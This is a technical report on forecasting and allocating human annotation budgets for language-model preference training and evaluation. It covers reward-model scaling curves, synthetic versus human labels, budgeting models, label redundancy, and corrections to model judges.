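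The term containing K limits how selective the trained model can be. Choosing the best of N answers uses slightly less than log N of divergence, so an allowance of K is enough to choose among roughly e^K answers. The best of e^K draws is about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer has paid for comparisons without getting their full value. If K is much larger, the comparisons can't support such fine choices, and Aouad and colleagues warn of over-optimization.

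Neither argument depends on how accurate the labels are, so the bound also holds for noisy labels. A simple scheme achieves at least about 71% of the bound for very large budgets, so the slow growth isn't just a weakness of the proof. In this scheme, the developer compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set, and then picks from the highest-ranked suitable answers as far as K allows.

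The theory assumes that a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, but a reward model is meant to judge answers that nobody has compared. The proof therefore can't establish how real reward models behave.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and had a small language model write 600 answers to each, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 comparisons (two prompts) and all 300,000. They then used these models for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest true gain each model reached at any N.

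They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten reward models in each setting. For the 0.6-billion model, √log M gave an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M itself. So returns diminished much faster than a square root would imply. The researchers also repeated the test with noisy labels, changing 33.6% of them by letting the judge model sometimes choose the answer it scored lower, especially when the scores were close. R² fell to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion model and 0.963 for the 1.7-billion one, but the curves kept the same general shape.

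In its pure form, with a = 0 and K large enough not to matter, the law makes additional comparisons look very expensive. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 multiplies the gain by

√(log 300,000 ÷ log 10,000) = √(12.61 ÷ 9.21) ≈ 1.17

Collecting thirty times as many comparisons adds about 17%. Adding another 17% would take about 32 million comparisons, a further increase of more than a hundredfold.

These numbers are not enough on their own to set a budget. The researchers could find the best N because they had the judge's true scores, whereas a developer would have to buy more human comparisons to find it. Each increase in M also added new prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so someone who collects more comparisons on the same prompts, or a handful on each of many prompts, may see a different curve. The reward models were also small, and the formula fitted the larger ones somewhat less closely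 (0.972 at 4 billion parameters).

The comparisons also came from a single batch of answers by a model that never changed, and the reward models trained on them only once. The single pass probably matters little, because extra passes had no effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues, but the single batch may matter more. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model each time, the gain rises by βd log k, where β is the coefficient from their curve for reinforcement learning. They assumed, but did not test, that the coefficients stay the same from round to round. If that assumption is roughly right, the same number of comparisons is worth more when the developer spreads them over the project, as Meta did, and a curve from a single batch will understate their value.

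### Why a good fit can give a bad forecast

For the 0.6-billion model, a statistical test could not distinguish √log M from log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). √log M had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models, at least when the labels were clean. Suppose both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Between those points they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise, which noise in ten measurements can easily hide. Beyond 300,000 they separate quickly. The table shows how many comparisons each curve requires to reach a target above the top of the data, with the target's distance above that point given as a share of the rise between 600 and 300,000.

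| Target above the top | If gain follows √log M | If gain follows log M |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the rise | 630,000 | 560,000 |
| 25% | 2.0 million | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 14.7 million | 6.7 million |
| 100% | 1.2 billion | 150 million |

For a small improvement, either curve gives a usable answer. For a target 1.5 times as far above the top, one curve predicts 14.7 million comparisons and the other 6.7 million, though both fit the same data almost equally well. Developers would need measurements well beyond 300,000 comparisons to tell the curves apart.

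### When people are the judges

Both curves also rise without limit, which may not happen with human judges. The 70-billion-parameter judge applied one standard to every pair, and even in the noisy runs its errors were random, so they averaged out over enough labels. People disagree about what makes an answer good, and they share biases, such as a preference for long answers, that don't average out.

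In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a far larger collection of human choices, about 15 million pairs of answers to questions on the Stack Exchange forums, where the two answers in each pair had received different numbers of votes. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the test. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as ones with a factual error, models of every size kept improving with more data, following a power law. On six tests with checkable right answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six and the 1.5-billion model on none, while the 7-billion model got worse on two of the harder ones. On tests of which answer people or a model judge preferred, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size and sometimes made the predictions worse.

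Wang and colleagues think style explains part of this. Early in training, the reward model picked the more popular answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Later training went mostly into learning the exceptions, so the model gradually relied less on length. Some of the test judges still favored longer answers, so a better reward model could look worse to them. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help, and they could not fully explain why.

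The choice of test can change the estimate more than the choice of curve. The 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 answers on two public benchmarks, both scored by model judges. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge picks the better answer, results peaked after 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs. A developer targeting Arena Hard would have collected about 17 times as many pairs as one targeting Alpaca Eval.

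The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the choices, dropped suddenly late in training, at about 12.6 million pairs. This was one event in one run, but a pilot of 10 million pairs would have shown no sign of it.

Forum votes cost nothing to collect, and they can replace some paid labels. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward models on three existing datasets. The model trained on about 7,000 comparisons predicted Arena users' choices 63.3% of the time, and the one trained on about 800,000 did so 66.2% of the time. The datasets differ in more than size, but three points is a small gain for about a hundred times as many comparisons. A model trained first on forum votes and then on only the 7,000 comparisons reached 64.9%. On a test with off-topic and faulty answers, it scored 86.6%, compared with 83.4% for the model trained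 on the larger dataset alone. If free data can cover part of what developers need, the number of comparisons they have to pay for depends on what it doesn't cover.

### Human and synthetic labels for the same money

Synthetic data, meaning examples or preference labels produced by a model instead of a person, is the other way to avoid paying for human judgement. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared how much of each kind of data the same budget buys. They assumed that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on the reported cost of a red-teaming dataset from 2022. At commercial rates for running the models, a synthetic comparison cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. A budget of $100 therefore bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness comparisons. At $1.30 each, the 6.7 million and 14.7 million comparisons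 in the forecasts would cost about $8.7 million and $19 million.

The researchers trained Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in a dataset, then ran DPO on the comparisons, making two passes over the data at each stage. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000, and the researchers also tested human data at $13,000 (10,000 comparisons). A judge model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

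Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and after that the win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the extra examples contained little that was new, because a single 8-billion-parameter model had written them all and a single model had labelled them. They also noticed an easily measured warning sign. As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Such a rise is a reason to run a full evaluation, but its absence doesn't show that more training is safe.

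Human data showed the opposite pattern. On helpfulness, the best human source barely changed the models' performance at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources usually gave worse results than using the better one alone.

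The early results help explain the late gains. Even $1,000 bought only 769 human comparisons, well short of the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different training methods, so the threshold may not be exactly the same, but the results look much like a curve that starts flat. Banerjee and colleagues mostly took no measurements between $1,000 and $13,000, so their results don't show where in that range human data starts to help.

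Results also differed greatly between human sources. Results from HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines to compare assistants' answers, improved steadily as the budget grew. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, left all three models worse than before any training, and filtering the data by topic and score did not fix this. Wang and colleagues had also found Reddit votes much less useful than Stack Exchange votes, with 800,000 pairs from each, so the weakness probably isn't limited to one experiment. A pilot on one source of labels is therefore poor evidence about how another source will perform, even when people made all the choices in both.

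There are good reasons not to conclude from this that synthetic data is generally better. The models learned to imitate the preferred answers as well as to prefer them, so a dataset with better-written answers has an advantage regardless of who labelled it. The human summarization dataset dates from 2020 and contains summaries by much weaker models. The synthetic conversations copied the format and length of the dataset that supplied the helpfulness test. The judge was also a model, which would favour synthetic data if models share preferences that people don't have. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summarization. That is about as often as they agreed with each other, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by six points or more.

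Another assumption is the price of $1.30, which pays for a quick judgement from a crowdworker. Changing it to anything between $1.00 and $1.60 made little difference to the results. But the expert comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each. For work like that, the price gap would be far wider, and the quality gap might be too, since an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to write expert work worth comparing.

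### A misleading pilot

The hardest case to forecast in the study is Qwen learning to summarize from human comparisons. The researchers measured it at more sizes than the other cases and averaged two training runs at each size.

| Human comparisons | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 153 | $200 | 0.23 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 307 | $400 | 0.21 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
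| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

A developer whose pilot ended at 230 comparisons would have seen the win rate halve and might reasonably have cancelled the project. At 3,000 comparisons, the labels had cost $3,900 and the model was still worse than with no training. It needed about 6,000 comparisons to get back to its starting point.

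Suppose the target was a win rate of 0.50, which the model passed somewhere between 8,000 and 10,000 comparisons. If the pilot had ended at 769 comparisons, a curve in log M through its last two points would have put the requirement at about 14,000, which is fairly close. If the developer had bought more data and ended the pilot at 3,000, the same calculation would have given nearly 17 million. The larger pilot gives a worse forecast because it ends on a flat stretch, just before the steepest part of the recovery.

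Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small set of examples damages a skill the model already has, before there is enough data to build a better one. Olmo and Llama, which could hardly summarize before training, showed no such dip. This is one case on one task, but Qwen's curve resembles the irregular ones that Yan and colleagues found on tabular data. Developers could inexpensively guard against missing such a dip by scoring the untrained model on the same test before buying any labels. Without the 0.41 in the first row, the rise from 0.20 to 0.31 would look like slow but healthy progress, and a developer could not tell that 3,000 comparisons had so far made the model worse.

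## How should an annotation budget be sized and divided?

Most forecasts of the data requirement are wide ranges, but a developer has to order a specific number of labels. The best number depends on how likely each possible requirement is and on whether buying too few labels costs more than buying too many.

### Choosing a total

In operations research this is the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let Cu be the cost of each missing label, Co the cost of each surplus one, and F(q) the probability that the model needs q labels or fewer. Suppose the developer plans to buy q labels and considers adding one more. With probability F(q) the extra label is surplus and costs Co. With probability 1 − F(q) it fills a gap and saves Cu. It pays to keep adding labels until these balance, which happens when

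F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Take a pilot that gives a median requirement of 100,000 labels, with lognormal uncertainty of a factor of two per standard deviation. In other words, the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve, and there is about a 68% chance that the true figure lies between 50,000 and 200,000. Suppose a missing label costs nine times as much as a surplus one, because the developer has to arrange another delivery while the rest of the project waits. Then F(q) should be 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. That point on a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the budget is

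100,000 × 2^1.28 ≈ 243,000 labels

A budget of 243,000 labels will leave an average surplus of about 127,000. If a surplus label costs $1 and a missing one $9, this is still better than ordering the median of 100,000, because the expected cost of ordering the wrong amount is about $226,000 with the larger budget and $434,000 with the smaller one.

The budget is sensitive to both the cost ratio and the uncertainty. If a missing label costs only three times as much as a surplus one, the budget falls to 160,000. If the ratio stays at nine but a better pilot narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 1.4 per standard deviation, it falls to about 154,000.

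The rule fails when the model may never reach the target. If there is a 15% chance that the learning curve levels off below the target, no number of labels gives a 90% chance of success, and the formula has no finite answer. This happens because the formula assumes that each missing label costs $9 however many are missing. In practice, a developer would eventually give up and accept the loss.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, allow for this by charging a fixed penalty, P, for missing the target. One of their examples is a startup that loses $1 million in revenue if its object detector isn't accurate enough. The developer should then stop buying when the chance that the next label is the one that takes the model to its target, multiplied by P, has fallen to the price of the label, c. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation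 σ, this happens at

q = μ + σ√(2 ln(P / (cσ√(2π))))

A project might need 100,000 labels on average to reach its target, with a standard deviation of 40,000. If each label costs $1 and the penalty for missing the target is $1 million, the best choice is to buy about 186,000 labels, which leaves a 1.6% risk of missing the target. If the penalty is $100,000, the best choice is to buy no labels and give up the project.

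A developer who can't put a price on failure can choose an acceptable risk of it, such as 5%, and buy the amount of data at the 95th percentile of the forecast distribution. Mahmood and colleagues show that, for a single purchase from a single source, choosing a risk is equivalent to choosing a penalty for failure. Buying the mean amount would miss the target half the time, even if the forecast distribution were exactly right.

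### Buying in rounds

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 100,000 or 250,000 labels, and the penalty is severe. A developer with only one chance to buy has to order 250,000. With two chances, the developer can order 100,000, test the model and buy the other 150,000 only if it needs them, which averages 175,000. In general, if q₁ to q_T are the running totals at the end of each of T rounds and q₀ is the starting amount, the expected cost is

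the sum over all rounds t of c(q_t − q_{t−1})(1 − F(q_{t−1})), plus P(1 − F(q_T))

Each round's purchase counts only if the previous total was too small, and the penalty counts only if the final total is.

The developer still needs an estimate of F. Mahmood and colleagues get one from the learning curve, in a procedure they call Learn-Optimize-Collect:

1. Measure the learning curve on subsets of the existing data, as before.
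2. Draw 500 random resamples of these measurements, fit a power law to each, and note the data requirement each curve implies.
3. Smooth the 500 estimates into a probability distribution.
4. Find the purchases, over all remaining rounds, that minimise the expected cost.
5. Make only the first of these purchases, retrain the model, and repeat with the new measurement added.

They tested this on six image datasets, with a range of targets for each, using the same kind of simulation as in their earlier study. They compared it with buying the amount of data a single power law implied. The table gives some results from the 2022 version of *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*. The last column is the average spending above the true minimum, counting only the targets the method reached.

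| Dataset | Rounds | Targets missed, single power law | Targets missed, new method | Extra spending, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1 | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| CIFAR10 | 5 | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K (street scenes) | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| BDD100K (street scenes) | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes (road maps) | 1 | 95% | 52% | 16% |
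| nuScenes (road maps) | 5 | 62% | 0% | 4% |

The method missed far fewer targets, and with five rounds it usually did so at little extra cost. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the power law was tested without the correction factor that the same group had used before.

The CIFAR10 dataset has 50,000 images, and the penalty for missing a target equalled the price of 10 million, so the best order should have left almost no risk of falling short. Yet the method missed 60% of the targets in one round, probably because the estimated distribution was wrong. Resampling a few measurements shows how far the curve would move if they had come out differently, but not whether a power law is the right curve. A developer who buys up to the 90% point of such a distribution will probably fall short more than 10% of the time.

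Developers often buy data from several sources at different prices. To account for this, Mahmood and colleagues give each source its own power law and add the contributions together. With labelled street scenes at $1 each, unlabelled ones at 1 cent and five rounds of buying, their method missed 2% of targets, compared with 21% for the plain forecast. With only one round, it could perform badly. When half the classes in CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) cost twenty times as much as the other half, it still missed 40% of targets and spent an average of about 43 times the minimum on those it reached, even with the most expensive 1% of cases excluded.

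Adding the contributions also assumes that one source doesn't change the value of another, which is doubtful for human and synthetic preference data. Banerjee and colleagues usually found that spending the whole budget on one source beat splitting it. If each source had its own diminishing returns and the gains added up, splitting would often do better.

### More items or more labels per item

Part of the budget pays for testing, where the developer can have one person judge each of many items or several people judge each of fewer items. Benchmark makers often collect several labels per item and take the majority vote. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that this wastes labels when the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers.

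To see why, suppose each label is correct with probability a, and one model is more accurate than the other by a margin of ε. Wrong labels blur the difference, so on average the test shows a margin of only (2a − 1)ε. A majority vote of three is correct with probability 3a² − 2a³, which multiplies the visible margin by

1 + 2a(1 − a)

Taking a majority vote of three labels per item multiplies the margin by at most 1.5. But the same budget then covers only a third as many items, so the margin would have to be √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large to stand out equally well from chance. One label per item is therefore better. Dorner and Hardt proved this result for large budgets and checked small ones by computer, where one label per item was best in all of the nearly five billion combinations of settings they tested.

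In the GDPval example, a single expert was right about 82% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 1.30. By the same rough reasoning, 1,000 tasks with three experts each would separate two models about as well as 1,680 tasks with one expert each. The single-expert design needs 44% fewer judgements (1,680 instead of 3,000).

But that design needs 680 more tasks, so using three experts per task becomes cheaper if writing a task costs more than about two judgements. The design still saves money for short chatbot prompts, which cost almost nothing to write, but not for professional assignments that take a day to prepare.

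The advantage of single labels also disappears when the developer needs to know a model's exact accuracy, not just which model is better. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 76% against labels that are right 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Collecting more single labels also won't help if the errors favour the worse model, for instance because it trained on part of the test set and learned the mistakes. A larger test would then pick the worse model more reliably, whereas majority votes might remove enough of the mistakes to reverse the result. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend collecting several labels per item on a small first sample, to find unclear instructions and unsuitable annotators, before switching to one label per item. Developers can do this during a pilot.

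Another option is to request extra labels only for items whose first labels leave doubt. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten annotators sharing a budget of 15,000 labels, and stopped labelling each item once the estimated confidence passed a threshold. This let the same budget cover about 50% more data in one setting and about 23% more in another.

For training data, the evidence is mixed on whether to relabel old examples or label new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added wrong labels to a standard set of handwritten digits and found that the more wrong labels they added, the more relabelling helped compared with labelling new examples. However, Dorner and Hardt cite work on fine-tuning language models that found new examples were the better use of the budget at realistic noise levels. A developer can use the agreement rate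 in the pilot as a guide, since relabelling helps most where annotators often make mistakes.

### Choosing which answers to compare

If the developer picks pairs of answers at random, many comparisons will involve two poor answers and reveal little about how to recognise a good one. The scheme in Aouad and colleagues' proof, for example, compares every pair within a set, so 10,000 comparisons cover about 141 answers, and the best of 141 random answers is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If each winner instead meets a new answer, the same number of comparisons covers 10,001 answers, and the best is on average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. This assumes a single prompt and judges who never make mistakes, since one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

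Active selection methods try to get some of this benefit while allowing for error. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates a reward model's uncertainty from how far its last layer of weights could move and still fit the comparisons collected so far. From several candidate answers, the method picks one that is likely to be the best, then pairs it with either another strong answer or the one whose result against the first is hardest to predict. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between these two ways of choosing the second answer.

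They tried this on a language model with 70 million parameters, using a larger reward model in place of the human judge. After 1,400 comparisons, reward models trained on random pairs predicted the judge's choices 56.1% of the time, and those trained on selected pairs up to 59.7%, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 54.9% and up to 63.5%, from a single run.

An improvement of 8.6 points is large, but it is hard to convert into a number of labels saved. The selected pairs did better with 1,400 comparisons than the random pairs did with 3,500. This is weak evidence of a saving of more than half, because the random pairs did slightly worse with more data, so that run was probably unlucky or poorly tuned. A developer would also have had to guess the best mix in advance, and it changed from an even balance at 1,400 comparisons to only strong rivals at 3,500.

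Active selection can do worse than random choice, as it did on some tasks when Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most. Noisy verdicts can also reduce a selection rule's advantage. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a rule for choosing which answers a model judge should compare in order to find the best few. The rule beat every alternative when the judge gave each pair one fixed verdict. When verdicts could change between queries, as they do in practice, it still beat comparing every pair in turn but no longer had a clear lead over two established methods.

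The best pairs to label also depend on what the labels are for. To rank finished models, a developer wants comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the models' scores, and these may be of little use for training a reward model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives rules for choosing which models to compare on which prompts within an average budget. One rule makes the range around each model's score as narrow as possible, while another reduces the joint uncertainty about all the scores. Because pairs differ in how useful they are for a given purpose, a pilot on random pairs may not predict how many selected pairs a project needs.

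### Demonstrations, comparisons and cheaper labels

Developers also pay people to write demonstrations, which are example answers for a model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues paid for both demonstrations and rankings to train InstructGPT, but one split of the budget can't show whether another would have worked better. In principle, a developer should move money from one kind of data to the other until the last dollar spent on each brings the same improvement.

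That works only if both kinds of data have diminishing returns from the start. Gao and colleagues found that reward models can learn very little from their first comparisons, so a developer who tests only a few hundred would conclude that all the money should go to demonstrations. That is probably right for a very small budget but could be a serious mistake for a larger one. The pilot has to include enough comparisons to get past this early stage before the two kinds of data can be compared fairly.

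*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) measures a similar trade-off between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, accurate ones for yes-or-no questions. When a cheap label cost 1 cent, budgets of $17 and $65 were best spent entirely on cheap labels, and one version of the method reached 69% and 75% accuracy respectively. At $257 and $1,025, the best split was 90% of the money on cheap labels and 10% on accurate ones, which gave 76% and 82%. At $4,097, it was best to buy only accurate labels, which gave 86%.

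These figures depend heavily on the price of the cheap labels. When they cost 50 cents each, the same version of the method did no better than guessing (50%) with a budget of $17, and reached only 61% with $257. With $4,097, their price made no difference because the best plan didn't include any. So the best split for a pilot can be wrong for the full project, even when the task and the prices stay the same.

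### Using human labels to guide machine labels

A developer can also use human labels to improve the machine labels themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this with 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. They began with a stage of eight rounds, which handled about a million pairs:

1. People check a set of pairs under a strict protocol. They may use search engines and language models, but have to make the final judgement themselves.
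2. A reward model trains on machine-labelled pairs, and the researchers test it on the human-labelled ones.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the system looks for similar pairs that nobody has checked. It retrieves eight if the reward model got the answer wrong. If the reward model got it right, the number shrinks as its confidence grows, from four at 60% confidence to one at 90%.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in front of them as examples, and the system combines their verdicts.

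The human labels are therefore used both to find the reward model's weak spots and as examples for the models that label more data in those areas. After the eight rounds, language models and two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked data, filtered and relabelled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

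Of the resulting reward models, the one with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 79.3. On a benchmark of real human preferences, it scored 70.6, compared with 64.2 for the earlier model.

Liu and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its effect. They conclude that data quality mattered as well as quantity, and that the human labels, the human examples shown to the machine labellers and the strict protocol all contributed.

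The method saves human work, but less than the ratio of 40 million machine-processed pairs to a much smaller human-checked set suggests. Some of the public data already had human labels that other people had paid for, and the researchers put all of those pairs into the first stage. The search for weak spots is also limited to pairs that resemble known mistakes, so it won't target a kind of failure that is missing from the human-checked set. A developer in a new field with no public preference data would have to pay for much of the variety that public data supplied here.

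### Correcting a model judge

Human labels can also correct a model judge when the developer is testing a finished model. The judge scores a large number of answers, people score a small random sample of them, and the difference on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's bias:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small one

Suppose the judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers. On another 500, which people also check, the judge passes 83% and the people pass 77%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 78%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is correct on average however biased the judge is. A refinement gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. With the best weight, the result is at least as precise as using the human labels alone.

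Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the human and machine scores, the correction is worth at most as much as multiplying the human sample by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

so the share of human labels saved is at most ρ². They prove that no other unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail scores and random sampling, even with unlimited machine scores.

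If a judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the correction saves at most half of the human labels. This is likely when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge.

For example, suppose a strong model gives 1,000 answers, 900 good and 100 bad, and a judge agrees with people on 90% of them. The judge makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. The table shows how much the correction could save for three judges like this.

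| Bad answers the judge catches | Good answers it wrongly fails | Agreement with people | Most human labels it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 | 90% | 44% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 90% | 20% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 90% | none |

Even the judge that catches every bad answer also fails an equal number of good ones, so people still have to find out what share of its failures are real. The last judge passes everything. High agreement with people doesn't by itself show whether a model judge saves any human work, though developers often use it to justify model judges.

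Without correction, a weaker judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the tested models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. On a task with two possible answers, the judge marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so the best model ranks last. If a developer knows only that a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, it can safely trust only differences of more than 20 percentage points between models.

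In experiments with models that are now well out of date, the savings were often smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, judges giving pass-or-fail scores could save more than half the human labels only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, GPT-4 as judge came close to saving half the labels for some models but never did. Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass or fail helped a little. Dorner and colleagues also note that in earlier studies the correction rarely saved more than a third of the human labels.

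The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. It rises from twice the human labels to eight times if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model. A developer might get such a judge by training one specially or by giving it an answer key. Choosing which answers people check, instead of sampling at random, could also help, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests, sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely did better than a factor of two. The same mathematics applies to cheap human labels, so if crowdworkers are less accurate at judging than the model is at the task, their verdicts can replace at most half of the expert ones.

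This limit applies to testing, where the aim is an unbiased measurement. If a developer would need 1,000 expert comparisons to measure a new model precisely enough, and the judge is no better than that model, experts still have to make at least 500 of them. The limit doesn't apply to using machine labels in training, where the aim is a better model, so it doesn't contradict the Skywork results.

Some developers try to avoid the human sample by correcting for a known bias, such as judges' preference for long answers, but they need some human labels even to decide whether to make the correction. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that correcting for length helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. On a set of machine-written summaries, where people also scored longer summaries higher, the same correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones.

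## Does a more capable model need more human feedback, or less?

A more capable model can usually learn a task from fewer human judgements. But its work tends to take longer to check, and the people able to check it charge more. The cost of one kind of review is

cost = judgements × reviewers per judgement × hours per review × price per hour

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 judgements, each from one reviewer who takes 15 minutes and costs $50 an hour, for a total of $125,000. The next model needs only half as many judgements, but each takes a specialist two hours at $150 an hour, so the total rises to $1.5 million. Needing fewer judgements halves the cost, but the longer reviews multiply it by eight and the higher rate triples it. The original budget would cover only 416 of the 5,000 judgements.

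The four factors also affect each other. A developer with less accurate reviewers needs more judgements or more reviewers per judgement. Longer reviews may recover some of the accuracy.

### Learning from fewer examples

The best-known early evidence that larger models need less data comes from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), in which Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text and then on Python code. They measured how much the text had helped by asking how much extra Python a model without the earlier training would have needed to do equally well. If D is the amount of Python data and N the number of parameters, the help from the text was proportional to

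D^0.18 × N^0.38

Making the model ten times larger multiplies this by 2.4. Getting the same increase from more Python data would take about 130 times as much. The formula holds when Python data is scarce. The task was only to predict code, which required no human judgment.

The same result holds somewhat more weakly for preference data. Based on the trends that Stiennon and colleagues measured for summaries, doubling the size of the reward model helps about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

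Newer studies of fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job) support the same conclusion, but less consistently. In Nechaev and colleagues' estimates for chest X-rays, the strongest models needed far fewer cases than the weakest. But in the study that made forecasts from 32 labelled examples, accuracy before fine-tuning did not predict the number of labels needed. A planner can expect a stronger model to need less data, but can't work out how much less from its starting accuracy.

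In all of these studies, stronger models learned from the same material as weaker ones. In preference training, though, the stronger model usually also writes the answers that people compare. People then more often have to choose between two good answers, as happened with Llama 2, and this probably pushes the amount of feedback needed back up.

For a similar reason, testing takes more human judgements as the improvements between releases get smaller. If people prefer a new version 60% of the time, a developer needs about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780, and at 52%, about 4,900.

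### Replacing people with automatic checks

The number of human judgements needed can fall almost to zero when a computer can check the answers. A developer can train a model on mathematics problems with known solutions, or on programming tasks with tests, without paying anyone to read the attempts. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

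The remaining judgements are then the slow ones. Suppose a project needs 8,000 judgements that take six minutes each and 2,000 that take an hour each, for a total of 2,800 hours. If automatic checks replace all the short ones, the number of judgements falls by 80% but the hours fall by only 29%. The price per hour will probably rise, since the remaining work is more likely to need a specialist.

People also have to build the checks. For tests of long tasks, developers often pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks, which gives them a human result for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. By comparison, the $100,000 price of GPQA, a set of very hard science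 questions, shocked many academics in 2024.

### Longer work to review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

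Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. But the horizon measures how long a person would take to do the work, and checking it may be much quicker. One way to allow for this is to write

hours per review = constant × (task length)^s

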